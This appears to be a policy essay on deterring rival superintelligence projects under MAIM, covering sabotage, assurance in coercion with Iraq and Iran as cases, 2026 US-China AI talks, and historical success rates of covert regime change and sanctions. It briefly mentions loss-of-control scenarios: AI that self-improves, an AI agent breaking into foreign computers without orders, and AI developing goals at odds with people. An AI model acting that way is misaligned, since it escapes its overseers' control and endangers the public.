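MAIM works only if each side knows roughly what the other is doing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that they often won't know. Satellites and customs records can reveal chips and data centres, but progress also comes from new algorithms and more efficient use of data, which are much harder to see. DeepSeek's R1 model reportedly surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. Research is also spread over many laboratories, and a breakthrough might come faster than spies could report it.

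A government could therefore act on a false alarm or miss a real threat. In Arnold's example of the first mistake, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips, concludes that China is surging ahead, and sabotages what was really a national cloud computing scheme. In the opposite case, American spies miss a new model design and China gets superintelligence first. Since the second mistake looks fatal, each side will be tempted to act on weak evidence, and each knows that the other is tempted too. More spying might help, but the same spies could steal the designs and speed up their own country's project.

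Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of this, but they blame the race. They argue that any attempt to build superintelligence would frighten rivals who couldn't see it clearly, even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and that inspections would at least reduce the guesswork. They also think that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to reach superintelligence, which is long enough to respond. They don't think deterrence needs a precise line either. Nobody knows exactly how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit.

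The grid comparison answers only half of the objection. A vague line can make the state building AI more careful, but it doesn't help the state that has to decide whether to attack. Everybody would notice a blackout across the United States, whereas a data centre running a recursion might look from outside like any other busy data centre. The proposed line has also become harder to find since 2025. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the crucial role of AI coding agents in AI engineering may already be an early stage of the feared self-improvement. If AI takes over the research one task at a time, there may be no obvious day when it becomes "fully" autonomous.

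Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, suggests that states publicly agree to punish cheats afterwards, so that anyone who gains by breaking a deal on superintelligence loses more than they gained. This doesn't depend on catching the cheat in time, but it does require punishing a state that might by then be unbeatable. Manheim's answer is to include instructions in the agreement for the future superintelligence itself to put things right. That requires a superintelligence that cares what people agreed before it existed, and a state willing to cheat might build one that doesn't.

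### Sabotage and the fear of overthrow

A government that has tied its survival to AI may treat an attack on its data centres as an attack on itself, even if the saboteurs had no other target. Under MAIM, China attacks American projects because it fears being "disempowered", which in Delaney's first premise means that the Communist Party has fallen or that China is no longer a great power. But if superintelligence in American hands threatens the party's survival, so does an American attack that cripples the Chinese project meant to keep up. Delaney adds that China has reason to distrust American promises about its sovereignty, because the United States has sometimes pursued regime change against governments that challenged its core interests.

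Hendrycks and Khoja regard sabotage as self-defence. Rehman and his colleagues called the threat "unilateral and coercive", and Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and could even count as an act of war. This argument may persuade the side doing the sabotage, but the other side will have its own account of who started it, especially if it thought it was only trying to catch up.

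American proposals for responding to attacks on American AI suggest how Beijing might react to attacks on its own. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, calls for the United States to commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if a foreign state attacks its AI infrastructure. Seth Baum and colleagues made a similar proposal in 2022. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), they thought that threats of retaliation for attacks on essential AI infrastructure could let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully. These proposals aim to deter attacks on data centres, whereas MAIM depends on data centres staying vulnerable to them. A government could hardly expect its own data centres to be protected in this way while it threatened to sabotage its rivals'.

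Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, writes that Beijing has dismissed some warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, notes that China's state security minister wrote in September that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. Since Beijing is already wary of requests to slow down, it is unlikely to interpret a wrecked training run charitably.

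The ladder is supposed to deal with this, since small early attacks can show that the saboteur's aims are limited. Delaney thinks they would also leave time for negotiation. But Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can work even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage, and it is hard to signal limited aims while staying anonymous. Anonymous sabotage lets Chinese leaders avoid a public humiliation, but they can't learn from it what the attacker wants or what would make the attacker stop. A saboteur that identifies itself can explain this, though doing so also puts pressure on them to retaliate. A missile strike on Chinese soil would create that pressure whatever Washington said about its aims.

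The saboteur's behaviour would probably be more convincing than its explanations. Delaney expects that if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead at home, the United States would escalate, and that China would do better to accept limits on its own AI in exchange. The same should hold with the roles reversed. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks hold back Chinese AI while the American company presses on, and a Chinese leader would be right to see this as a bid for dominance. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) criticize Hendrycks and Khoja for asserting that states cannot trust their rivals with superintelligence and not asking whether a state could earn some trust.

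Even an intervener that wants to leave the rival government alone may change its mind. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Bolton also wants to remove the Iranian government, partly because of nuclear proliferation. If a rival rebuilds its AI project after every act of sabotage, some officials will conclude that the government is the real problem.

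## The case for reassuring rival governments and negotiating

A rival government can also agree to limit its own AI development. Saboteurs have to find a project and may have to wreck it again once it recovers, but a government that accepts limits can open its data centres to inspectors, account for its chips and tell its companies which models they may train. Outsiders would struggle to check most limits without help from inside, because satellite photographs don't show improvements in algorithms.

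People who favour negotiation think destabilization makes an agreement harder to reach. A government that expects foreigners to overthrow it whatever it does has some reason to hide its laboratories from them and no reason to let them in. If this argument is right, American plans to weaken the Communist Party could raise the risk of catastrophe even if nobody carries them out.

### Why a threat needs a promise

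Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped American thinking about nuclear deterrence, argued that a threat works only if a promise comes with it. A guard who shouts "stop or I'll shoot" is also promising not to shoot someone who stops. In international politics this promise is called assurance, a credible commitment not to attack or overthrow a state that complies. A government can give assurance without being friendly to its rival, but it has to keep the threat in place.

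The table below applies this to a government facing a demand to limit its AI. The numbers are arbitrary. The government loses 20 if it accepts the limits and 100 if it falls, and it always falls if it refuses.

| | Government complies | Government refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **With a credible promise** | −20 | −100 |
| **Without a credible promise** | −120 | −100 |

If the promise is credible, the government does better by complying. Otherwise it expects to fall either way, and complying only adds the burden of the limits. A harsher threat doesn't help. If losing power counted as −1,000, the bottom row would be −1,020 and −1,000, and the government would still refuse.

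In practice neither the threat nor the promise is certain. Let *q* be the chance that the government falls if it refuses, *p* the chance that it falls if it complies, *K* the cost of the limits and *R* the cost of losing power. The government gains by complying only if

*q* − *p* > *K* / *R*

In the example *K*/*R* is 20 percent, so complying has to cut the chance of overthrow by more than 20 percentage points to be worthwhile. This can hold even if the promise is quite unreliable. A government that expects a 90 percent chance of being overthrown if it refuses and a 50 percent chance if it complies should still comply. But if the demand is that the government give up power, *K* equals *R*, and no threat is large enough to make complying worthwhile, a point Pauly (2025) also makes in *The Art of Coercion*.

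Reid Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, argues that whatever a state does to make its threats more credible also tends to make its target doubt that complying will prevent an attack. He calls this the assurance dilemma. Suppose a build-up on the border raises the target government's estimate of the chance of attack from 60 to 90 percent if it refuses and from 10 to 80 percent if it complies. Complying now reduces the risk by only 10 points instead of 50, so a government that would have complied before the build-up now refuses. Estimates of how often American threats have worked range from only 18 to 31 percent, and Pauly thinks weak assurance is an underrated reason for the failures.

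Pauly gives three sources of the fear, all of which would come up in talks about AI. First, the threatening state may keep up the pressure because it has other demands. Washington also wants things from Beijing on trade and Taiwan, so it would have to say exactly which penalties would end in return for limits on AI. Second, someone else may spoil the deal, such as an ally that attacks on its own or a Congress that refuses to lift sanctions. Third, a government that admits to a secret project may have the admission used against it. Pauly's remedy for this last problem is to tell the government what its rivals already know, so that admitting to the project gives them little new to use.

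### Iraq, 1991–2003

Iraq is an unusually good test because the American-led forces that invaded in 2003 captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings with his advisers. In April 1991, after a coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, UN Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Under paragraph 22, the ban on Iraqi exports would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had done so. This offer was valuable because Iraq had imported 70 percent of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals before the war.

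The United States undercut the UN's terms within seven weeks. On 20 May President George H. W. Bush said he did not want to lift the sanctions "as long as Saddam Hussein is in power", according to a timeline by the Institute for Public Accuracy, an advocacy group. *Baker Says Sanctions Must Stay as Long* (Fletcher and Theodoulou, 1991) reported that Secretary of State James Baker told Congress the same thing two days later, and that this went beyond what the UN required. The United States had a veto in the Security Council, so it could keep the sanctions in place whatever the inspectors found. It also had a reason to distrust incentives. *A Hope, Not a Policy*, a history of American policy in the Gulf crisis, describes how the United States supported Iraq in the 1980s in the hope of moderating it, then concluded from the invasion of Kuwait that rewarding Saddam was pointless.

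Saddam at first ordered uranium enrichment work to resume. The threat of renewed war changed his mind, and in 1991 he had his stocks of illegal weapons destroyed. But he did it secretly, got rid of most of the records, and told inspectors only what he thought they already knew. His advisers feared that a full confession would give the Americans a pretext to attack. By August 1991 he was complaining that he had given up everything and that the Americans had offered nothing in exchange, "not even a piece of bread".

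In November 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring in the hope of immediate sanctions relief, but didn't get it. In 1994 Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait to press for relief, then backed down. In August 1995 his son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan and gave information about them. Iraq then handed over boxes of documents that it had planted on Kamil's chicken farm. The CIA concluded in 2004 that this had been a genuine attempt to disclose the programmes while saving some face. At the time, Western governments took the new revelations as proof that Iraq was good at hiding things and must be hiding more.

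In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, then secretary of state, set out the American position in *Policy Speech on Iraq* (1997). She rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. She said Iraq had to obey every Council resolution and prove its "peaceful intentions", which she thought it would never do under Saddam, and she looked forward to talking to a "successor regime". She also said that Iraq's economy would have recovered if it had complied early on, which is hard to reconcile with what Bush and Baker had said in 1991. Iraq's ambassador to the United Nations replied the next day in *Letter dated 27 March 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1997), which quoted paragraph 22. He was right on the narrow legal point, since the paragraph makes the end of the export ban depend only on Iraq's weapons obligations.

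Iraq signed a new inspection deal in February 1998. The Los Angeles Times' *Albright Says Iraq Deal Satisfies Main U.S. Goals* reported that Washington would block any easing of sanctions even if Iraq complied with the deal. By then Saddam was telling his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. He stopped cooperating with the inspectors in August. In October Congress made his removal official American policy, and in December the inspectors left just before four days of American and British bombing.

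The same pattern held in the last confrontation, in March 2003. The United States gave Saddam 48 hours to leave the country, but President George W. Bush said in private that American troops would go in even if he left. The troops found no stockpiles of banned weapons, and Bush later wondered why a man without them would accept a war he was almost sure to lose. Pauly argues that Saddam and his officials had stopped believing that anything they did would prevent the war.

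Saddam, however, caused some of the distrust himself by lying to inspectors from the start. Threats also got results without much assurance. Iraq destroyed its weapons in 1991 after Bush and Baker had said that sanctions would stay, partly because it hoped France and Russia would get them lifted anyway. In November 2002 it let inspectors back in under the threat of invasion, and Pauly concedes that his theory fails this test. But the threats never produced proof that Iraq had disarmed, even though it had. In an AI agreement, compliance that nobody can confirm would be nearly as bad as no compliance, since a rival that suspects a secret training run will probably start one too.

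Sanctions may also have served to keep Iraq weak. Brent Scowcroft, the elder Bush's national security adviser, said in 2003 that they had worked, because Saddam never rebuilt his conventional army. If the aim of sanctions is to keep a country weak, it can do nothing to have them lifted. Export controls on AI chips raise the same problem. They could be leverage for negotiations or a way of keeping China permanently behind, and Beijing won't make concessions to have them lifted if it believes the aim is to keep it behind.

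### The 2015 agreement with Iran

Iran's nuclear deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China is the best-known case of a hostile government accepting detailed limits and inspections. Iran agreed to it only four years after a NATO air campaign helped rebels overthrow Libya's Muammar Gaddafi, who had given up his own nuclear programme.

The main limits were on enriching uranium. A power station typically needs uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, and a bomb needs about 90 percent. For 15 years Iran could not enrich uranium above 3.67 percent or hold more than 300 kilograms of enriched material. It cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that do the enriching, from about 19,000 to about 6,100, and shipped some 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored the sites. By American estimates,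 the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb rose from two or three months to a year. In return, Iran got relief from the sanctions connected with its nuclear programme.

Pauly thinks the Obama administration succeeded because it made this relief believable. It made clear that it was negotiating over the nuclear programme and not over missiles or foreign policy, it separated the sanctions that would end from the rest, and it worked with Congress on a law that limited how far legislators could interfere. He also finds that Iran negotiated only once the danger of an Israeli attack had receded, which is the opposite of what you would expect if threats alone had persuaded it. The more conventional explanations are that both countries had new presidents and that Iran stood to gain a lot of money, and these could easily be true as well. And in 2003, when American troops had just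 taken Baghdad, Iran scaled back its work on a bomb without any assurance. But the concession was partial, and some of the work carried on in forms that were easier to deny.

Donald Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and restored the sanctions, although the IAEA had found Iran keeping to the main limits. His secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, then issued twelve demands that combined enrichment with missiles and Iran's armed allies, issues Obama had kept separate. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year. In July 2019 it exceeded both the 300-kilogram stockpile limit and the 3.67 percent enrichment limit. It began enriching to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent that April. By mid-2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about nine bombs if enriched further.

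Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They went to war with Iran again in February 2026, and this time one of their goals was to overthrow the government. In *An Unlearned Lesson* (2026), Galen Jackson, a political scientist at Williams College, writes that by July they had neither overthrown it nor won any major nuclear concession. He wants Washington to formally renounce regime change and seek an improved version of the 2015 nuclear deal.

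The order of events suggests that the deal restrained Iran while it lasted, and that withdrawing from it gave up this restraint for no obvious benefit. Critics said the deal only postponed the problem because its limits would expire, and nobody can know what Iran would have done in 2031. An AI agreement would probably be harder to write. A kilogram of uranium enriched to 60 percent is as useful to a bomb-maker in 2031 as it was in 2015, but better algorithms get more out of the same chips every year, so a fixed limit on computing power would soon be out of date.

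### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have started talking about AI but have agreed on very little. The September 2026 talks were the first on the subject under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). They took place just before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. Roytburg (2026) noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time. Xi used the visit to call for keeping AI "under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

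The summit produced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for handling AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. Both governments confirmed the channel and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The channel could be useful if, for example, one country's AI agent broke into the other's computers without being ordered to, but it doesn't limit what anyone builds.

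Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post, collects accounts of the outcome. Trump said the next day that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders accepted that humans must stay involved in military decisions made with AI. The Chinese government's brief account adds little. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) found that neither government had explained how the military part of the agreement would work.

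American accounts of these meetings warrant caution. After an earlier summit in May, the White House announced shared positions on Iranian and North Korean nuclear weapons that Chinese statements did not affirm, as the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) pointed out.

A few days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI might develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The tone had changed since June, when 求是网's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a set of expert essays on the journal's website, included one that dismissed panic about machines replacing humans as a misunderstanding that could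 lead to strategic mistakes. But the November article does not call for slowing down, and some readers take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a shift in policy. Jacquesthibs notes that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which is roughly what the article warns about.

All this makes it harder to argue that Beijing regards talk of AI catastrophe as just an American trick. Senior people in the party now seem willing to let the idea appear in print, and the government is willing to discuss AI with a country that restricts its access to chips. It doesn't follow that China would accept inspectors or stop a training run. Beijing gives up very little by talking, and it might be doing so to gain time, look responsible abroad or get the export controls relaxed. It may also fear social disorder more than rogue machines, as the Straits Times' *AI Armageddon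 looks different from China* (2026) argues. That fear could still support a deal, but not with a country that seemed to be encouraging the disorder. A more substantial concession, such as letting foreigners count the chips in a Chinese data centre, would be better evidence that China would accept limits, though the United States hasn't offered comparable access either.

### Objections to a deal

One objection is that the next US president can withdraw from any agreement this one signs. That happened to the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and Chinese officials will have noticed. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) found in survey experiments that a reputation for going back on past bargains can make a state's later assurances less believable, so the 2018 withdrawal probably hurt US credibility with other governments as well as Iran's.

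Supporters of negotiation reply that a treaty ratified by the Senate is harder to abandon than the 2015 deal, which was never a treaty. However, 67 votes for an agreement with China would be very hard to find. Supporters also argue that the two sides could move in small steps, so that neither gives up much before it sees what the other does. Some informal promises last, like John F. Kennedy's 1962 pledge not to invade Cuba. The formula above requires only that compliance leave the government noticeably safer than refusal, not certainty.

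The best reply is that China wouldn't have to rely on an American promise as heavily as Iraq or Iran did. It would keep its nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would also presumably limit both countries, so Beijing could restart its programme at once if Washington walked out. This would be less reassuring if one side could gain an unbeatable lead by cheating for a few months, which is why verification matters so much.

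China's strength makes assurance less valuable to it, though. If Beijing thinks it has only a 5 percent chance of being overthrown if it refuses a deal, even a perfect promise is worth at most 5 points to it, well short of the 20 in the example. Assurance can then remove an obstacle to a deal, but China would need another reason to sign, such as access to chips, fear of losing control of its own AI, or fear of what the United States would do with superintelligence.

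The other main objection is that a reassured dictatorship gains time to make itself permanent. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) interprets Xi's talk of "strategic stability" in May as an attempt to extend the trade truce and win more "time and strategic space". If AI will soon let the Communist Party do without loyal soldiers and officials, it might need only a few quiet years to make its rule permanent.

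The risk of entrenching a rival government depends on what the agreement limits. A good agreement to delay superintelligence would also delay roughly the kind of AI that could replace an army, and so slow the worst form of entrenchment. It wouldn't affect the cameras, censorship and surveillance tools that China already has. Reassuring a government also rules out less than critics sometimes suggest. A promise not to overthrow it doesn't oblige anyone to sell it surveillance equipment or stop reporting on its prisons.

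A hostile regime can also change with time. Jackson points out that Egypt's hostility to Israel and the West eased after Gamal Abdel Nasser died in 1970, because his successor, Anwar Sadat, wanted to work with the United States and made peace with Israel in 1979. He thinks something similar might have happened in Iran if its enemies had waited. But an AI-entrenched autocracy is by definition one that waiting would not change. Someone who mainly fears permanent dictatorship will therefore find this reply weak, and might reasonably prefer a deal that also restricts how governments use AI on their own citizens. No such deal is on offer, and Beijing would very likely treat a request for one as an attempt to undermine the regime.

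## How often attempts to overthrow governments succeed

The case for bringing down a rival government because of AI depends partly on *s*, the chance that the government falls. Researchers can come closer to measuring *s* from history than any other part of the earlier formula, because they can count the attempts and see who held power afterwards. The most careful count covers US attempts during the Cold War.

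### The American record from 1947 to 1989

O'Rourke (2018), in *Covert Regime Change*, lists every attempt she could document by the United States to replace another state's leadership between 1947 and 1989. She chose this period because declassification rules, congressional inquiries and journalists have exposed an unusual amount of secret American activity from it. She collected thousands of documents, mostly from the CIA and the executive branch, and required at least three primary sources for each covert case. She leaves out the famous coups in Greece in 1967 and Argentina in 1976 because the evidence suggests that American officials may have known the plotters or expected a coup, but took no active part.

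Each case is a campaign against one country, so the three coups the United States encouraged in quick succession in Guatemala in 1954 count as one case. Secret aid that keeps an allied ruler in power counts only when it goes towards winning an election, because O'Rourke regards elections as scheduled opportunities for regime change. The list therefore includes covert help for Italy's ruling party but not covert support for the Saudi royal family.

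O'Rourke counts 64 covert operations and 6 overt ones. Her table lists 66 covert operations, but the United States called off two, in Syria and Grenada, before they started. She counts an operation as a success if the people the United States backed came to power during it. By this test, 25 of the 64 covert operations succeeded, or 39 percent. Four of the six overt ones did, which she gives as 66 percent. The overt successes were in Lebanon (1958), the Dominican Republic (1965), Grenada (1983) and Panama (1989), and the overt failures were in North Korea (1950) and Libya (1986).

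Six cases are too few to say much about overt operations. One different result would have changed the success rate to 50 or 83 percent. Even if overt operations worked no more often than covert ones, four or more of the six would succeed by chance about one time in six.

Overt methods also vary widely in how often they succeed. Downes and O'Rourke, in *The Regime Change Temptation in Venezuela*, note that threats alone have removed leaders only in tiny states facing a great power that could easily invade, as when Stalin ousted the leaders of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940. When they wrote, in autumn 2025, the United States had never ousted a leader with air power alone. Civilians struggle to organize a revolt while being bombed, and armies are unlikely to stage a coup while fighting a foreign enemy. In all four of the overt successes, American troops went into a small country, such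 as Grenada, which had about 90,000 people.

O'Rourke argues that states attempt regime change for their own security, and only when two conditions hold. The dispute has to look permanent, usually because the rulers fear they would lose power if they gave in. The intervening state also has to know of a plausible alternative government that would want different policies, and American officials often struggled to find one. A dispute over AI could easily look permanent to American officials if the Communist Party had tied its survival to the technology. They would find it much harder to name a group that could govern China and would want to build AI more slowly.

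The success rate depended heavily on the aim. In O'Rourke's list, covert attempts to overthrow a military rival or break up its alliance succeeded in 3 of 23 cases. Ryan Grauer notes in Rovner and colleagues' roundtable that the first 18 of these all failed. When the aim was to stop a country from becoming a threat, for instance by joining the Soviet side, 12 of 24 attempts succeeded. The rate was highest, at 10 of 17, when the United States tried to keep a country in its own hemisphere under its influence. Destabilizing China over AI would most resemble the attempts against military rivals, which nearly always failed.

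### Success by method

The table gives O'Rourke's results for each covert method. The attempts add up to more than 64 because some campaigns used several methods.

| Method | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election interference | 16 | 12 | 75% |
| Coup | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| Support for democratic movements in dictatorships | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Support for armed dissidents | 35 | 4 | 11% |
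| Assassination | 3 | 0 | 0% |

The success rate for coups depends on the type of government. Nearly all the American-backed coups against democracies succeeded, compared with three of the six against dictatorships. All six of those dictatorships were military regimes or centred on one man. None was a one-party state, although these were the more common kind of dictatorship at the time. Well-organized ruling parties tend to keep better control of their armies and are better at buying off potential opponents, so the record provides very little evidence about the chance of a coup in Beijing. The last American-backed coup to succeed during the Cold War was in 1973, and O'Rourke suspects that governments in poorer countries have since become harder to topple.

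Arming dissidents was the most common method and one of the least successful. It worked in Guatemala, Nicaragua, Afghanistan and Chad, though the United States also used other methods in the first two. The Afghan operation cost more than $6.6 billion in 2015 dollars, more than any other covert operation of the period. Every attempt to help a region break away from a larger state failed.

None of the assassination plots worked either. South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, died in a coup the United States backed, but his killers acted without American approval.

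The high success rate for elections is partly misleading, because the American-backed parties in France, Italy and Japan were already ahead in the polls and might well have won without help. American money probably mattered more in Chile in 1964, where the United States gave Eduardo Frei's presidential campaign at least $20 million, or $8 per voter. This paid for more than half of the campaign.

### Why covert operations fail

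O'Rourke thinks the basic weakness of covert regime change is that an operation has to be large to bring down a strong government but small to stay secret. Every extra recruit might talk, take a bribe or turn out to be a spy. Herbert Weisshart, a CIA officer who worked against several communist governments, estimated that a Soviet resistance cell of ten people had a 50 percent chance of containing an informer. If every recruit carries the same independent risk, the chance rises to 75 percent for a group of 20 and 97 percent for 50.

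Secrecy matters less if the local opposition is already strong, because a little money or encouragement may be enough. But the dissidents who most wanted American weapons were usually much weaker than the government they were fighting, and the United States couldn't give them enough help to close that gap without revealing its role. Something similar happened in Venezuela in 2019. The United States recognized the opposition leader Juan Guaidó as interim president and backed a popular uprising, which collapsed when the army stayed loyal to Nicolás Maduro.

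Jon Lindsay, another contributor to the roundtable, thinks a covert operation can also reveal how little the intervener cares. A state that hides its role is probably unwilling to fight openly, while the government it is attacking has everything to lose and will resist fiercely. Lindsay suspects that new technology will lead to more interference but less influence, because cheap tools attract states that aren't very committed. If this is right, an AI that makes propaganda almost free could lead to many half-hearted attempts at destabilization.

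Planning also suffers because officials who want to protect the president speak in euphemisms, and the people carrying out the orders have to guess what they mean. Few outsiders get to ask awkward questions. In 1973 and 1974 the 40 Committee, the White House group responsible for reviewing covert action, approved more than forty operations without meeting in person. Failures often came as much from how officials used intelligence as from its quality. On several occasions CIA analysts or diplomats stationed in the target country warned that an operation was a mistake, and the White House overruled them.

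*The Coordination Tradeoff* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, compares 66 covert operations by the number of American agencies involved and finds that those with a moderate number did best. Extra agencies at first contributed useful expertise, but beyond a certain point the work of coordinating them outweighed the benefit. This fits O'Rourke's complaint about too little scrutiny, though the difficulty of an operation may also affect how many agencies join it. An attempt to destabilize an AI power would be hard to keep within a small group, since it would need experts on AI laboratories as well as on the country's politics and army.

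Even a well-planned operation can fail once it becomes public. The United States often stopped an operation as soon as it was exposed, leaving local allies on their own. Sometimes the intervening country's own politicians expose the operation. Speeches in Congress can endanger an operation even if the speakers support it. *Tip-toeing through the Tulips with Congress* (Nedal and Schramm 2025) finds that presidents started fewer covert regime-change operations when members of Congress paid more attention to covert action.

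Target governments have also learned to protect themselves. They can promote loyalists, set up rival security services to watch each other, and tighten border controls on money and weapons. Even a poor state can afford these measures. Choosing officers for loyalty and dividing them against each other can make an army fight badly in an ordinary war. A ruler who worries mainly about a coup may therefore leave the country easier to invade, but a nuclear-armed state has much less reason to fear an invasion.

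American officials often knew that the odds were poor. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, told President Eisenhower that the Guatemalan operation of 1954 had about a 20 percent chance of success. Eisenhower later said that he found this figure persuasive, and that an estimate of 90 percent would have made the decision harder. Richard Helms, a later director, wrote "One in ten chance perhaps" in his notes on a plan to keep Salvador Allende out of power in Chile. Officials went ahead because covert action was cheap and they expected to be able to deny it. The Guatemalan operation cost between $27 million and $62 million in 2015 dollars, while the overt invasion of tiny Grenada cost $322 million.

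In terms of the earlier formula, these officials accepted a low *s* because they thought that *F*, the risk if the attempt failed, was also low. They were often wrong to expect secrecy, since at the time people publicly accused the United States of interfering in more than 70 percent of the cases. Failure in Guatemala would have embarrassed the United States, but a government with a large AI programme could do much more in response, and it wouldn't need proof before it acted.

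The United States' persistence is still odd. Grauer counts sixteen new covert operations in the last decade of the Cold War. Nine supported dissidents, and only six of the sixteen succeeded. He doubts that rational calculation can explain why the United States kept trying. Preble (2019), in *Covert Wars, To What End?*, blames the ordinary temptation to do something, which is strongest in politicians who expect criticism if they do nothing. That temptation would probably be stronger in a government that believed a rival was months away from superintelligence.

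### Why the easiest targets mattered least

Covert operations succeeded 70 percent of the time against American allies, 10 percent against Soviet allies, and 43 percent against countries allied with neither. These differences are too large to be explained by chance. O'Rourke concludes that the operations worked best where the United States needed them least, in countries with little military or economic power, such as Guatemala and the Dominican Republic.

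American operations were easier in allied countries, where agents could travel freely and meet politicians without attracting attention. Many of these allies were democracies, where it was easy to fund a party secretly and elected leaders had often taken few precautions against their own generals. The United States also faced little organized resistance in much of Latin America. In operations in the Western Hemisphere, American armed forces were on average 217 times as large as the target's. In countries outside both alliances, the Soviet Union usually helped the side the United States opposed. Soviet allies had Soviet-style police forces and sometimes Soviet troops.

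France, Italy and Japan are exceptions, because they were powerful and important and the American-backed parties won. They were also friendly democracies where the United States was helping popular parties win or keep office. If O'Rourke leaves them out of her analysis, military and economic strength becomes a significant obstacle to success. With them included, strong states look harder to topple in a simple comparison, but strength has no clear effect of its own once she accounts for alliances and democracy. With only 64 cases, her statistics can't separate these factors very well.

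An estimate of the odds for China should therefore start much closer to 10 percent than to 39 percent. The earlier example used invented risks of 10 percent after a successful attempt and 25 percent after a failed one. With those risks and a 39 percent chance of success, an attempt is worth making if leaving the government alone carries a risk above about 19 percent. With a 10 percent chance of success, that risk has to be above 23.5 percent, which is nearly as high as the risk after a failed attempt.

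### Interference in elections

Dov Levin, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong, has studied election interference separately, using many more cases. His *Does foreign meddling in elections matter?* counts 117 attempts by the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) to help or harm a particular side between 1946 and 2000, affecting about one in every nine competitive national elections for a country's executive. The United States made 81 of these attempts and Moscow made 36. HKU Bulletin's *When Foreign Governments Meddle in Elections* (2024) puts his newer count at more than 180 since the Second World War.

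Levin finds that interference in an election raises the favoured side's share of the vote by about 3 percent on average, which can decide a close election but not a lopsided one. Open interference, such as a public promise of aid or a threat to withdraw it, works better than secret interference. A few days before Yugoslavia's 2000 election, for example, the United States promised to lift sanctions if Slobodan Milosevic lost power. His opponent, Vojislav Kostunica, won outright in the first round with 51.7 percent. Levin estimates that without American help the two would have been nearly tied, and that Milosevic could then probably have stolen the election.

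Levin's estimate is more useful than O'Rourke's 75 percent because he tries to isolate the effect of foreign intervention. If the backed party would have won anyway, O'Rourke still counts the intervention as a success, but the win doesn't raise Levin's average.

Failed interference in elections also seems to do less damage to relations. Levin says that the target country usually rebuilds its ties with the foreign power instead of retaliating, whereas O'Rourke found more military disputes after failed covert operations in general. Perhaps voters and politicians can forgive a donation to the losing party more easily than support for an armed rebellion. This would make election interference a fairly low-risk way to change a reckless AI policy in a democracy, although HKU Bulletin reports that it can increase corruption and domestic terrorism in the target country. It couldn't be used against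 China, which doesn't hold competitive national elections.

### Sanctions

A foreign government can also try to weaken a ruler by damaging the country's economy. Marinov (2005), in *Do Economic Sanctions Destabilize Country Leaders?*, analysed many countries over time and found that economic pressure destabilizes the leaders it targets. By this account, sanctions can change a policy only if they threaten the leader's hold on power, because a leader whose job is safe has little reason to make concessions.

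*Hazards or Hassles* (2015) argues that estimates like this were probably too high. Leaders who face sanctions, or the threat of them, may already have been more or less secure than other leaders. The same selection effect complicates research on coups. After accounting for it and using better data on how leaders lose office, the paper finds a much smaller effect and concludes that sanctions rarely destabilize their targets. This later result seems more reliable because it addresses an obvious weakness in the earlier work.

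Results also vary by type of government. *Economic sanctions and political stability and violence in target countries*, an overview of the research, reports that sanctions tend to threaten elected leaders but have no discernible effect on the stability of autocracies, except for personalist dictatorships, in which one ruler dominates the army and the party instead of depending on them. *Dealing with Tyranny* (2010), by Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright, attributes this to how regimes raise money. Personalist rulers tend to pay their supporters with foreign aid and taxes on trade, so they are vulnerable when sanctions cut off that money. Military and one-party regimes can usually raise taxes at home and spend more on favours and repression.

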